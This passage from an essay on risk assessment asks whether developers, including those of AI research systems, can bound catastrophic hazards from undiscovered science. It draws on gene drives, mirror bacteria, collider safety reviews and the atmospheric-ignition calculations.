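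Their design lacked the kind of safeguards the Harvard group had proposed eight months earlier. As *Evolutionary biology and genetic techniques for insect control* recounts, critics objected that the cutting and targeting parts were in one package, so nothing could stop or recall the drive once it had started. Safety depended on containing the flies. *Systematic Evaluation of Drosophila CRISPR Tools Reveals Safe and Robust Alternatives* says such work requires three layers of containment, locked rooms, a count of individual flies and a single experimenter. It compares this approach with one that keeps the two parts separate and can't invade a wild population. The safer method passed on mutations about as efficiently and took about 36 days, so the riskier one saved at most 11 days and was somewhat more convenient.

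Disclosure seems to have been worth doing, mainly because it alerted other people to the hazard. It plainly didn't control the San Diego experiment, but secrecy at Harvard wouldn't have stopped that experiment either, since the San Diego group reached the idea independently. Secrecy would also have left everyone else without a published set of safeguards. Later work also supported the safeguards. In *Molecular safeguarding of CRISPR gene drive experiments*, Champer, Chung and colleagues (2019) found that drives split into two parts, and drives aimed at artificial target sites, performed much like standard ones in flies.

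iGEM's experience shows that a hazard can be identified without being under control. iGEM runs an international competition in which student teams engineer living things. Its safety committee had discussed gene drives but assumed it had several years to write a policy. According to *iGEM and Gene Drives*, a University of Minnesota team tried to build a gene drive in 2016, only 11 months after a key publication showed that the method worked in yeast. The students had considered the ecological risks and proposed a second drive to undo the first. They didn't get a working drive, and iGEM regards the episode as a near miss.

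A developer that reviewed safety once a year and waited for a published warning about CRISPR drives would have had eight months' notice before the flies, and might not have held a review in that time. If it had watched for the missing part instead, it would have had two chances, in 2013 and 2014, to notice that the part had arrived, provided someone at those reviews knew Burt's paper.

Researchers then quickly extended drives to new species in the laboratory, building them in one malaria mosquito in 2015, in another, *Anopheles gambiae*, in 2016, and in mice in 2019. By 2018 a drive had suppressed caged populations of *A. gambiae*. Use in the field has been far slower. In November 2026 *Malaria control*, from the news site SciDev.Net, still described gene-drive research as "nearing Africa", with open questions about who controls its risks and rules. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads,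 Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that countries still lack the evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks. Some of this delay comes from people waiting for permission and data before they release anything. A safety case shouldn't count that part as warning time, because a careless or hostile builder could skip it.

### Mirror bacteria, a hazard described in advance

Many of life's molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. Nobody has made one or yet knows how to.

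*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024) argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Its 38 authors include Esvelt and George Church, who had also worked on the 2014 gene drive paper, and some researchers who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Most of the group were initially sceptical of the danger.

The group argued that mirror bacteria might multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and would often miss mirror versions. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. The bacteria probably wouldn't starve, because some common nutrients have no handedness. An engineer could make them dependent on an artificial nutrient, but evolution or human error could defeat this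 safeguard, and someone else could remove it on purpose. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat a whole ecosystem. The group couldn't rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, and it saw few benefits that researchers couldn't get in other ways.

The facts behind this argument had long been available. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) traces the concern to 1992, when scientists writing in *Science* warned that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life". According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, Church and Ed Regis saw the same isolation as an advantage in their book *Regenesis*, which presented mirror life as a contained system that wouldn't affect other organisms. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells.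 A thorough analysis of the hazard came in 2024, 32 years after the first warning.

Few of the critics want to build a mirror bacterium now. They mostly doubt how much harm one would do. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) agree that the risks far outweigh the benefits, but they don't think mammals would be defenceless, because antibodies can recognise the coats of mirror-form amino acids that some ordinary bacteria have. They also suggest that mirror microbes might already live undetected on Earth, in which case the rest of life may be able to cope with them, though they stress that they have no evidence for this.

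Others are more favourable to the technology. *Synthetic Mirror Bacteria as a Frontier for Chiral Synthetic Biology and Biocontainment* suggests that reversed chemistry might itself provide some containment, without removing the risk. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes symposia in Japan where speakers discussed new drugs and materials as well as the dangers.

Researchers can settle part of this disagreement without building anything dangerous. The mismatch between mirror life and ordinary life is symmetrical, as *Microbial Primer* points out, so how well ordinary bacteria grow on mirror nutrients should indicate how mirror bacteria would fare in the wild. This is encouraging for safety cases more generally, because the hazard depends on future science but is described specifically enough that researchers can test part of it today.

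Policy moved quickly by the standards of the field. In 2025 several American funders ruled out paying for mirror organisms, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. A British government science note, *Mirror life* (2025), urged regulators to distinguish useful mirror molecules from cells that can copy themselves. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for a broad class of dangerous biological research, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in that class. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational design, except when it involves certain foreign entities, and stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. In September the Chinese news site Huxiu, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reported that no government had yet banned the research by law and that scientists disagreed about whether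 to ban it now.

No one knows how long the warning will turn out to be. Adamala and colleagues wrote that the capability was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 10 to 30 years, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports estimates of up to 50. In the latter, the biologist Jack Szostak, one of the 38, explains that the answer depends on how many of the steps prove difficult: "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?" None of these estimates is a firm lower bound. In 2011, someone could have concluded from years of slow progress on redirecting enzymes that practical gene drives were decades away, but the gene-drive flies came four years later.

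### Setting the cases side by side

| | Atomic bomb | CRISPR gene drive | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early description of the danger or capability | 1914, in a novel | 1960, as pest control | 1992 |
| Missing piece | A reaction that releases more neutrons than it absorbs | A cutting enzyme that is easy to redirect | A way to build a living cell from synthetic parts, with mirror versions of those parts |
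| Arrival of the missing piece | December 1938 | 2012 | Not yet |
| Time until people saw the consequence | About a month | About two years | They saw it in advance |
| Discovery-to-capability gap | Six and a half years | Under three years | Unknown |
| Main source of delay | Industrial production | Noticing the connection | Unsolved scientific problems |

The gaps in the table depend heavily on which event marks the end of each one. The Trinity test detonated a full-sized weapon, whereas the 2015 flies were kept in a locked room. Fermi's reactor of December 1942, which produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, is arguably a fairer match for the first CRISPR drive in an animal, and it came just under four years after the discovery of fission. But a drive copies itself, so a few escaped flies might have been enough to start it spreading in the wild. Demonstrating a gene drive in the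 laboratory therefore nearly amounted to having the dangerous capability.

The starting point is just as uncertain. The gap for gene drives is 12 years if counted from Burt's paper and 55 if counted from the 1960 meeting. The definition used here starts with the enabling discovery, which makes sense for a developer who wants to know how long they would have to react to a new finding. But people usually identify that discovery after they know what it enabled.

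### The dangers that never arrived

A worse problem with the table is that fission and gene drives are famous because they worked and did so quickly. Someone who collected only such cases would conclude that dangerous ideas usually become real within a few years of the key discovery.

The nuclear isomer weapon shows that a scientific report can suggest a new weapon without leading to one. In 1999 a team led by Carl Collins at the University of Texas at Dallas reported that X-rays from a dental machine could make a long-lived, high-energy form of hafnium release its stored energy early. Gram for gram, that material holds roughly 300,000 times as much energy as TNT, so the report suggested a new kind of bomb, and the Pentagon's research agency took an interest. In 2001 a group at Argonne National Laboratory reported no such effect using a far more intense X-ray source. Collins's team stood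 by its results, but no weapon followed. If the table included this case, its gap would be blank, probably because there was no discovery to measure from.

Mirror bacteria have also been slow to arrive so far, as nobody has built one in the 34 years since the first warning. Gene drives looked disappointing for most of their history. Lyttle's 1977 flies led to nothing in the wild, and Burt's design stalled for a decade.

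Selection also biases the known cases in the other direction, because they can't include dangerous consequences that nobody has noticed or that a government has kept secret. So the known cases over-represent feared capabilities that were achieved quickly, and leave out the dangers that would count most against a claim of completeness. Nobody knows how far the two biases offset each other.

The shortest known gap, a little under three years, is not a safe minimum for a developer to assume. Even if there were no selection bias and the next gap came from the same distribution as the two completed ones, it would have a one in three chance of being shorter than both, because each of the three would be equally likely to be the shortest. With n past cases the chance is 1/(n + 1), so getting it down to 1 per cent would take 99 comparable cases. No one has that many, or a fair way of choosing them.

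The fruit fly case may be unrepresentative, but it is enough to refute the claim that a new discovery always leaves five years to prepare, which no number of slow cases like mirror bacteria could prove. These few chosen cases can still show which facts to check: whether a design is already in print, which part is missing, and how many laboratories could use that part on the day it appears. In 2012, Burt's gene drive design had been public for nine years, the missing part had just become available, and a rapidly growing number of laboratories were learning to use it.

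## Can a hazard be bounded without knowing its mechanism?

Before the atomic bomb and the gene drive, a few people foresaw part of what was coming, such as the harm or the missing component, but nobody foresaw enough to complete a list of hazards. Two philosophical arguments suggest that this was more than bad luck.

Karl Popper gave his version of the argument in 1957, in the preface to a book attacking theories that claim to foretell history. Mises Wire sets it out in three steps: the growth of human knowledge influences the course of history; nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow; therefore nobody can predict the course of history. Popper believed he had shown this "for strictly logical reasons", a phrase quoted in naimisha_forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* He supported the second step by arguing that anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery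 today would already have made it.

To claim that a list of hazards is complete, even for undiscovered science, is to predict the growth of knowledge, because the claim implies that no future finding will add a hazard. If Popper is right, no developer can justify such a claim. But his second step, that we can't predict the growth of knowledge, holds only for the full content of a discovery. Burt described what a DNA-cutting enzyme would have to do nine years before anyone had a convenient one. Partial forecasts like Burt's can add hazards to the list, but they can't show that it is complete.

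The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that today's scientists are probably missing some alternatives to their theories, because past scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence and that later scientists accepted. This matters because scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, as Fermi's team did for its supposed new element, and that works only if the true theory is among the candidates they considered. Stanford's argument applies just as well to hazards, so it gives a reason to doubt that a list of hazards is complete when a workshop of experts finds nothing to add. Science now has far more people looking for alternatives, which may shorten the wait for a missing idea but doesn't show that today's list is complete.

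The main reply to both arguments is that a mechanism-independent bound doesn't require a list of mechanisms. A life insurer can't say what will kill a particular customer, and doctors may not have identified every disease, but a long record of deaths includes those from unknown causes. The insurer can use it to estimate an upper bound on next year's losses, as long as next year resembles the years on record. Physicists have tried to use the history of the universe in the same way.

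### How survival limits a risk

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at very high energies. After letters and newspaper articles asked whether it might destroy the Earth, the laboratory's director commissioned a review. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, examined three possibilities:

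- A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet.
- It might tip empty space into a state of lower energy, a change called vacuum decay, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- It might make a dangerous strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary atoms.

Nature has been running similar experiments for billions of years. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei, and they collide with the Moon, with stars and with one another. Suppose that every collision has the same small chance p of starting a disaster, and that nature has already made N of them. The chance that all N were harmless is

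(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN).

If p were as large as 10/N, this chance would be about 1 in 22,000, so the absence of any disaster is strong evidence that p is smaller. A common cutoff is p = 1/N. If the collider will make n collisions, its total chance of disaster P is at most np, so

P ≲ n/N.

The cutoff is lenient, because if p were 1/N there would still have been a 37 per cent chance that no disaster occurred in nature. For 95 per cent confidence the bound must be three times as large, or 3/N, just as 3,000 test runs without a failure bound the failure rate at one in a thousand.

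The formula does not depend on how a disaster would happen. For vacuum decay, Jaffe and colleagues updated a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees. They counted about 10⁴⁷ suitable collisions between iron nuclei in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us by now. RHIC was due to make 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Nuclei as heavy as gold are much rarer in cosmic rays, and counting only those weakens the bound to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

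### Bounds for a particle that may not exist

Strangelets were a harder case. Most theorists expected any strangelet to have a positive charge, so it would collect electrons and stay in the wall as a harmless, unusual kind of atom. A negative one would attract an ordinary nucleus, absorb it and perhaps repeat the process. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, estimated that such a strangelet could turn the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

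Jaffe and colleagues used cosmic-ray collisions with the Moon, which has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. The comparison with RHIC is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so a strangelet would fly off at high speed and probably break up in the lunar soil. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. To allow for this, the reviewers divided the number of lunar collisions by a million. They then calculated the bound under four assumptions about which natural collisions count as equivalent to RHIC's.

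| Collisions treated as equivalent | Number on the Moon | Number after the discount | Bound for RHIC's ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at an older accelerator's lower energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, at the lower energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 (no bound) |

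The published bounds range from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, and the collisions most like RHIC's give no bound. Jaffe and colleagues relied most on the strongest bound because theory suggested that strangelets would form more easily at lower energies and that iron was a reasonable substitute for gold. These reasons are sensible, but they are claims about the mechanism.

Dar and colleagues avoided the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that collide almost head-on in space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in the gas that forms new stars, and each contaminated star would explode much like a supernova. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had increased that rate by half. This limits the chance of making a dangerous strangelet to at most 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or 2 in 100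 million over RHIC's planned life.

### Kent's objections

A chance of 2 in 100 million sounds negligible. The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied it by the world's population at the time:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

The weakest of the lunar bounds allows 60,000 expected deaths. Kent wasn't predicting any deaths, and he stressed that the true risk might be exactly zero. He argued that anyone relying on a bound alone must be willing to proceed even if the risk is as large as the bound permits. He doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He drew a comparison with British rules on radioactive waste to argue that the acceptable risk of killing everyone should be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if future generations count for nothing. Expected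 deaths are a standard way to compare risks, though De Rújula reportedly thought it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the population. Kent's test seems the right one when a bound is the only argument for safety.

Kent also caught plain errors. Dar and colleagues had concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but at the limit of their own bound, the expected number of Earth-destroying events in that time is one. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven reviewers had written that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they deleted the reassurances, improved the lunar bounds tenfold and explained that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As Kent understood it, the American government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the original version. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed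 readers to that version.

Kent later guessed that good physicists had made such a mistake because the Moon's survival seemed to leave an enormous safety margin. If RHIC were nearly certain to destroy the Earth, the first version's figures would imply about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e^(−10,000), effectively zero. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of lunar strangelets would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Its survival was therefore overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster but hardly any evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

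In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent took the part of a devil's advocate and looked for hidden assumptions about how strangelets behave. He found several ways in which the bounds could fail:

- Perhaps only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make dangerous strangelets. The lunar bounds then disappear, whatever the strangelets' speed.
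- Strangelets might last long enough to be dangerous in a laboratory but decay long before a star could form around them, so supernovae would tell us nothing.
- In space, a strangelet would mostly meet hydrogen. It might turn into something harmless there, yet grow when it met the heavier nuclei on Earth.
- A slow strangelet might break up more easily than an ordinary nucleus. Dar and colleagues had assumed that the two were about equally tough.

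None of this makes a dangerous strangelet more likely, as Kent acknowledged, but it shows that the bounds for strangelets depended partly on mechanism. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that under worst-case assumptions, observation alone gave no fully satisfactory limit, and they relied on theory. One model, for example, predicted that a typical dangerous strangelet would appear once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. That is a strong argument, but it covers only one proposed mechanism, not everything that might go wrong.

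### The Large Hadron Collider

The next big review had to deal with similar gaps. It covered the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN was about to open and which collides protons at much higher energies. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 full LHC programmes on the Earth, a billion on the Sun and 10³¹ across the visible universe. By the simple formula, the Earth's survival bounds the risk at only 1 in 100,000. The Sun's survival bounds it at one in a billion, which by Kent's method still allows six or seven expected deaths, so the safety argument also had to rely on the survival of other stars.

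Most attention had turned to microscopic black holes, which the LHC could make according to some theories with extra dimensions of space. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), CERN's 2003 safety report had relied on such black holes evaporating, which physicists widely accept but had never observed. Ellis and colleagues still expected any black holes to evaporate almost at once, but they added an argument from cosmic rays in case some were stable. This argument had to account for speed, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move very fast. If it had an electric charge, ordinary matter would stop it inside the Earth. If it were neutral, it could pass straight through, so the Earth's survival would be weak evidence that stable black holes are harmless.

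Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, closed most of this gap with white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. How fast a black hole would grow depends on the distance at which gravity switches from its extra-dimensional form to its familiar one. Nobody knows this distance, so they considered every value. If it is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to seriously harm the Earth than the solar system will last. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed known white dwarfs that are at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous value is left. At each uncertain step, they assumed the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the star.

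This is a better model for a safety case than the RHIC bounds. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, the argument about stars matters only if physicists are wrong about evaporation and also about how black holes lose their charge. Each layer covers for a failure in the one before. (The chance that the whole argument contains a mistake is a separate problem.)

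For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues had new data from RHIC, which had by then collided copper nuclei. Copper nuclei are close to iron in size, and the same model described the results for copper and gold. The particles' speeds also fitted the assumptions behind the lunar bound. RHIC had therefore tested some premises of its own safety argument, though only after the decision to start it. The supernova bound was less help, because far fewer natural collisions occur at the LHC's energy. Dar and colleagues had calculated that the safety margin for the LHC's heavy nuclei would be some 53,000 times smaller than RHIC's, which would weaken their ten-year bound to about one in a thousand.

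### Evidence that only survivors see

All these arguments treat survival as evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that this reasoning is flawed because nobody can observe that their own planet has been destroyed. Every observer therefore sees a record of survival, whether disasters are rare or common. They published this objection after RHIC had been running for five years.

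They answered it by looking at objects whose destruction we would have survived to notice. The other planets have kept their normal masses and sizes for 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old. The Moon, which was important in the RHIC review, provides weaker evidence. Dar and colleagues thought that a runaway strangelet would release several million electronvolts for every proton and neutron it consumed. If the Moon exploded this way, the energy reaching the Earth would kill everyone.

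Vacuum decay needs a different answer because it travels at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom based their argument on when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late for a habitable planet. If vacuum decay often wiped out whole regions of space, few regions would last long enough to form late planets, and most observers would live on early ones. From this they derived an upper limit of one sterilising catastrophe per billion years, with 99.9 per cent confidence. They assumed natural collisions were at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to cause such a disaster, which gave an annual accelerator risk below 10⁻¹².

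Kent objected again, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. An asteroid or a strangelet can destroy a planet only after it has formed. If such disasters strike at a constant rate, planets have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers whether they formed early or late, so we can't infer the rate from the Earth's formation date. He also noted that, on conservative assumptions, the Brookhaven figures supported a factor of only 10 rather than 1,000.

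Kent's objection refutes the general claim and the figure of 10⁻¹², but it weakens the argument about vacuum decay less, because vacuum decay could destroy a region before its planets form. This exception matters because vacuum decay is the hazard for which the collider reviews come closest to a bound that doesn't depend on mechanism, and the one for which observer selection most distorts the evidence.

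### Could the same argument cover organisms or AI?

The collider reviews suggest three conditions for a bound of this kind.

- A natural process must be at least as severe as the planned activity, in every respect that could matter to the harm.
- It must have happened many more times than the activity will. To get a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ from the simple formula, nature must have run 10 billion trials for each one planned.
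- A disaster must leave traces that a surviving observer would recognise.

Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound doesn't generally apply to disasters that become possible only with new technology, such as engineered microorganisms and nanotechnology.

Engineered organisms have a natural counterpart in the new microbes that evolution has produced over billions of years. A developer could use this record to argue that a small change of a common natural kind is unlikely to produce something that overruns the planet. But evolution's intermediate forms must survive and reproduce, whereas an engineer can make many changes at once and skip forms that would have died. An engineer can also aim for a particular result, unlike cosmic rays, which strike at random. The consequences of natural changes are also not always visible. If a natural gene drive wiped out a species of fly 100,000 years ago,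 we might not be able to distinguish that from any other extinction.

A bound based on natural trials fails more clearly for mirror bacteria, because there are no known trials and N is therefore zero. Imperiale and Casadevall are in effect looking for some when they suggest that mirror microbes might already live undetected on Earth. If biologists found such microbes living widely and harmlessly, that would be evidence for a bound.

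AI systems that do research meet none of the three conditions. The closest natural trial is human research, which has gone on for centuries without a discovery that ended civilisation. But the systems of most concern would be faster or more capable than human researchers, so that record doesn't include a trial as severe. The trials also aren't repetitions of one experiment, because each discovery changes what the next researcher can do. The operating record of earlier AI models has the same problem, since developers build new models to do what the old ones couldn't. A clean record may also be misleading, because a dangerous result can go unrecognised. Physicists split uranium for four years before anyone realised they had done it, and an AI system could already have produced a dangerous result whose consequence no one has noticed.

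A developer can still make narrow use of a bound on a physical activity without knowing what the AI system will discover, provided the activity meets the three conditions. For example, if the system proposes a collider experiment that stays within the range nature has tested, the cosmic-ray bounds apply exactly as they would if a physicist had proposed it.

### Limits on energy, material and speed

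Some bounds come from physical law and need no record of past trials. Giddings and Mangano relied partly on such a bound for microscopic black holes. They couldn't know what happens inside one, but to grow large it would have to pull in matter from distances much greater than its own size. At those distances it acts only as a source of gravity and an absorber of matter, and well-tested physics limits how fast matter can reach it, whatever it is like inside.

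Limits of this sort are usually very loose. In 1937, the committee that Rutherford imagined could have used Einstein's equation E = mc² to limit the energy of any explosive without knowing about fission. The limit for the 64 kilograms of uranium in the Hiroshima bomb is about 1.4 billion tons of TNT. The real explosion was about 13,000 tons, so the limit would have been correct but about 100,000 times too high. The committee would have learned that atomic weapons could be catastrophic, which H. G. Wells had already suggested, and would have had no reason to think them impossible.

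Even this cap covers only the energy stored in the device. A match contains very little energy but can burn down a forest. A proton collision at the LHC releases about as much energy as two colliding mosquitoes, as Ellis and colleagues put it, but the feared disasters would have drawn on the mass of the Earth. If a hazard feeds on its surroundings or copies itself, the material available to it is everything it can reach, which for a new pathogen could be the whole human population.

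Limits on speed can be more useful. A gene drive that spreads only through inheritance can at most double its number of carriers in each generation, unless it also helps them leave more offspring. Starting from one animal in a million, it needs at least 20 generations to reach the whole population, however it works. For an animal that breeds once a year, that gives people at least 20 years in which they might notice it. For fruit flies, the minimum is less than a year, and releasing many carriers at once could shorten either period. The corresponding limit for computer attacks is the speed of light, at which a signal travels halfway round the world in about 0.07 seconds.

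The limits also miss information, the most important output of an AI system that does research. The instructions for a dangerous experiment might fit on a few pages, and sending them takes almost no energy. A developer can get a tighter bound by limiting the material that anyone could use to carry out the instructions. Like the sealed tank of water, a laboratory can't release more of a toxic substance than it holds. But the laboratory would also have to show that nobody could make more of the substance from its other materials, and new chemistry might make that possible.

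Theoretical work can cast doubt on a physical limit, as it did with the limit on black hole formation in colliders. Jaffe and colleagues imagined all the energy of a RHIC collision squeezed into the smallest possible space, and found that gravity would still be only about 10⁻²² as strong as needed to form a black hole. This large margin depends on the assumption that gravity follows its familiar law at tiny distances. Theories with extra dimensions allow gravity to be far stronger there, so the LHC's reviewers could not just repeat the calculation and relied instead on black hole evaporation and the survival of stars.

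## What happens to a bound when accepted science is wrong?

A bound holds only if the argument behind it is correct. Ord and colleagues argue that when a catastrophe is very unlikely, the chance of a mistake in the argument often matters more than the probability it produces.

Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the statement that the safety argument is sound. Scientists who calculate a risk of one in a billion have found P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if they made no mistake. People deciding whether to go ahead need P(X), which is

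P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A).

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose also that the catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, again at one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the original calculation would hardly change it. Even if the scientists had concluded that the catastrophe was impossible, the answer would still be one in a million.

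One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical journals, which retract about 6 papers in 100,000. The analysis estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, though such errors may be less common in the hard sciences.

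The one in a million is an estimate, because it depends on a guess about what happens if the argument fails. Assuming the worst, that a flawed argument means certain catastrophe, removes that guess:

P(X) ≤ P(X | A) + P(not A).

In the example this comes to about one in a thousand, which is a bound only if one in a thousand is a justified upper limit on the chance of a flaw. To show in this way that the risk is below the threshold of 10⁻⁷ a year, a developer would need an argument with less than a one in ten million chance of being wrong, and it's hard to see how anyone could show that about a single argument.

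### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide a safety argument into three parts that can fail. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts with a theory of gravity. The model applies this theory to the case in hand, with positions and masses for the asteroid and the Earth and a decision about which other planets to include. The calculation is the arithmetic done on the model. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, then

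P(A) = P(T)·P(M | T)·P(C).

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's theory of gravity can pass although it isn't exactly right.

Calculation errors are common. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, and roughly 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flaws, mostly from rounding and copying. Calculation errors are also the easiest to remove, because another team can repeat the work. Checking a theory is much harder, because the checkers usually learned the same theory.

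Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being inadequate, and the model and the calculation each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing. The argument then has a 2.1 per cent chance of being flawed. Perfect checking of the arithmetic would cut this to 1.1 per cent, and a perfect model as well would cut it to 0.1 per cent. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the chance that the theory is inadequate, which checking the model and the calculation can't reduce.

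Errors from undiscovered science are mostly errors in the theory behind a bound. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered, and even his upper figure was less than a hundredth of the true age. A scientist who left out radioactivity today would be using a bad model, because the theory now includes it. An unnoticed consequence of known science is also usually a gap in the model, while a wholly new phenomenon is a gap in the theory.

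### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a group of physicists at Berkeley, California. They included Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). The group was considering a bomb in which a fission explosion would set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller noticed that a fission bomb, with or without the fusion stage, would produce temperatures never before reached on Earth. The heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen nuclei in the sea, and if the reaction sustained itself, it would spread around the world.

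Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. The physicists immediately began further calculations. According to Ord, these convinced Teller and the others that a runaway reaction was impossible and had looked possible only because Teller had started with very pessimistic assumptions.

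The calculation compares the rate at which hot air gains energy from fusing nuclei with the rate at which it loses energy as fast-moving electrons give off radiation. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the Trinity test. They assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than they had reason to expect, and found that losses still exceeded gains at every temperature.

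The margin was thin at temperatures above 100 billion degrees, where the ratio of energy losses to gains fell to about 1.6. Only bombs much larger than any then planned could heat enough air to that temperature, and in such a large volume the electrons would also lose energy by scattering light, which would stop the reaction. The physicists also considered reactions in clouds of steam from the oceans and judged them less dangerous.

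Kent reports that they still noted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than their analysis allowed. They also wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of satisfactory experiments made further work "highly desirable". They therefore doubted both their model and some of the data behind it. Their pessimistic assumption about nitrogen covered errors in one quantity they knew to be uncertain, but it couldn't cover a process they had left out. Ord and colleagues likewise argue that, in risk assessment generally, choosing the most extreme values that fit the known data does not protect an argument against a mistake in its theory or model.

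The report gave no probability of catastrophe, but a figure was later associated with it. In a 1959 magazine interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the bomb project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a number, and in 2000 he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe thought Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

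As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected the interview, so he probably did say something like this and regard a risk of three in a million as roughly the most he could accept. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. The three-in-a-million figure is worthless as a measurement of the danger, but it suggests that the person in charge may have chosen his limit casually.

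The physicists were right that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Fermi jokingly took bets before the Trinity test on whether it would wipe out life on Earth, but physicists already knew that it couldn't. Ord criticises how they reached that conclusion. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people checking the danger also wanted the weapon. He suggests the project could have set up a second team to analyse the problem separately, and a red team to make the strongest case for stopping.

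### The lithium that was supposed to do nothing

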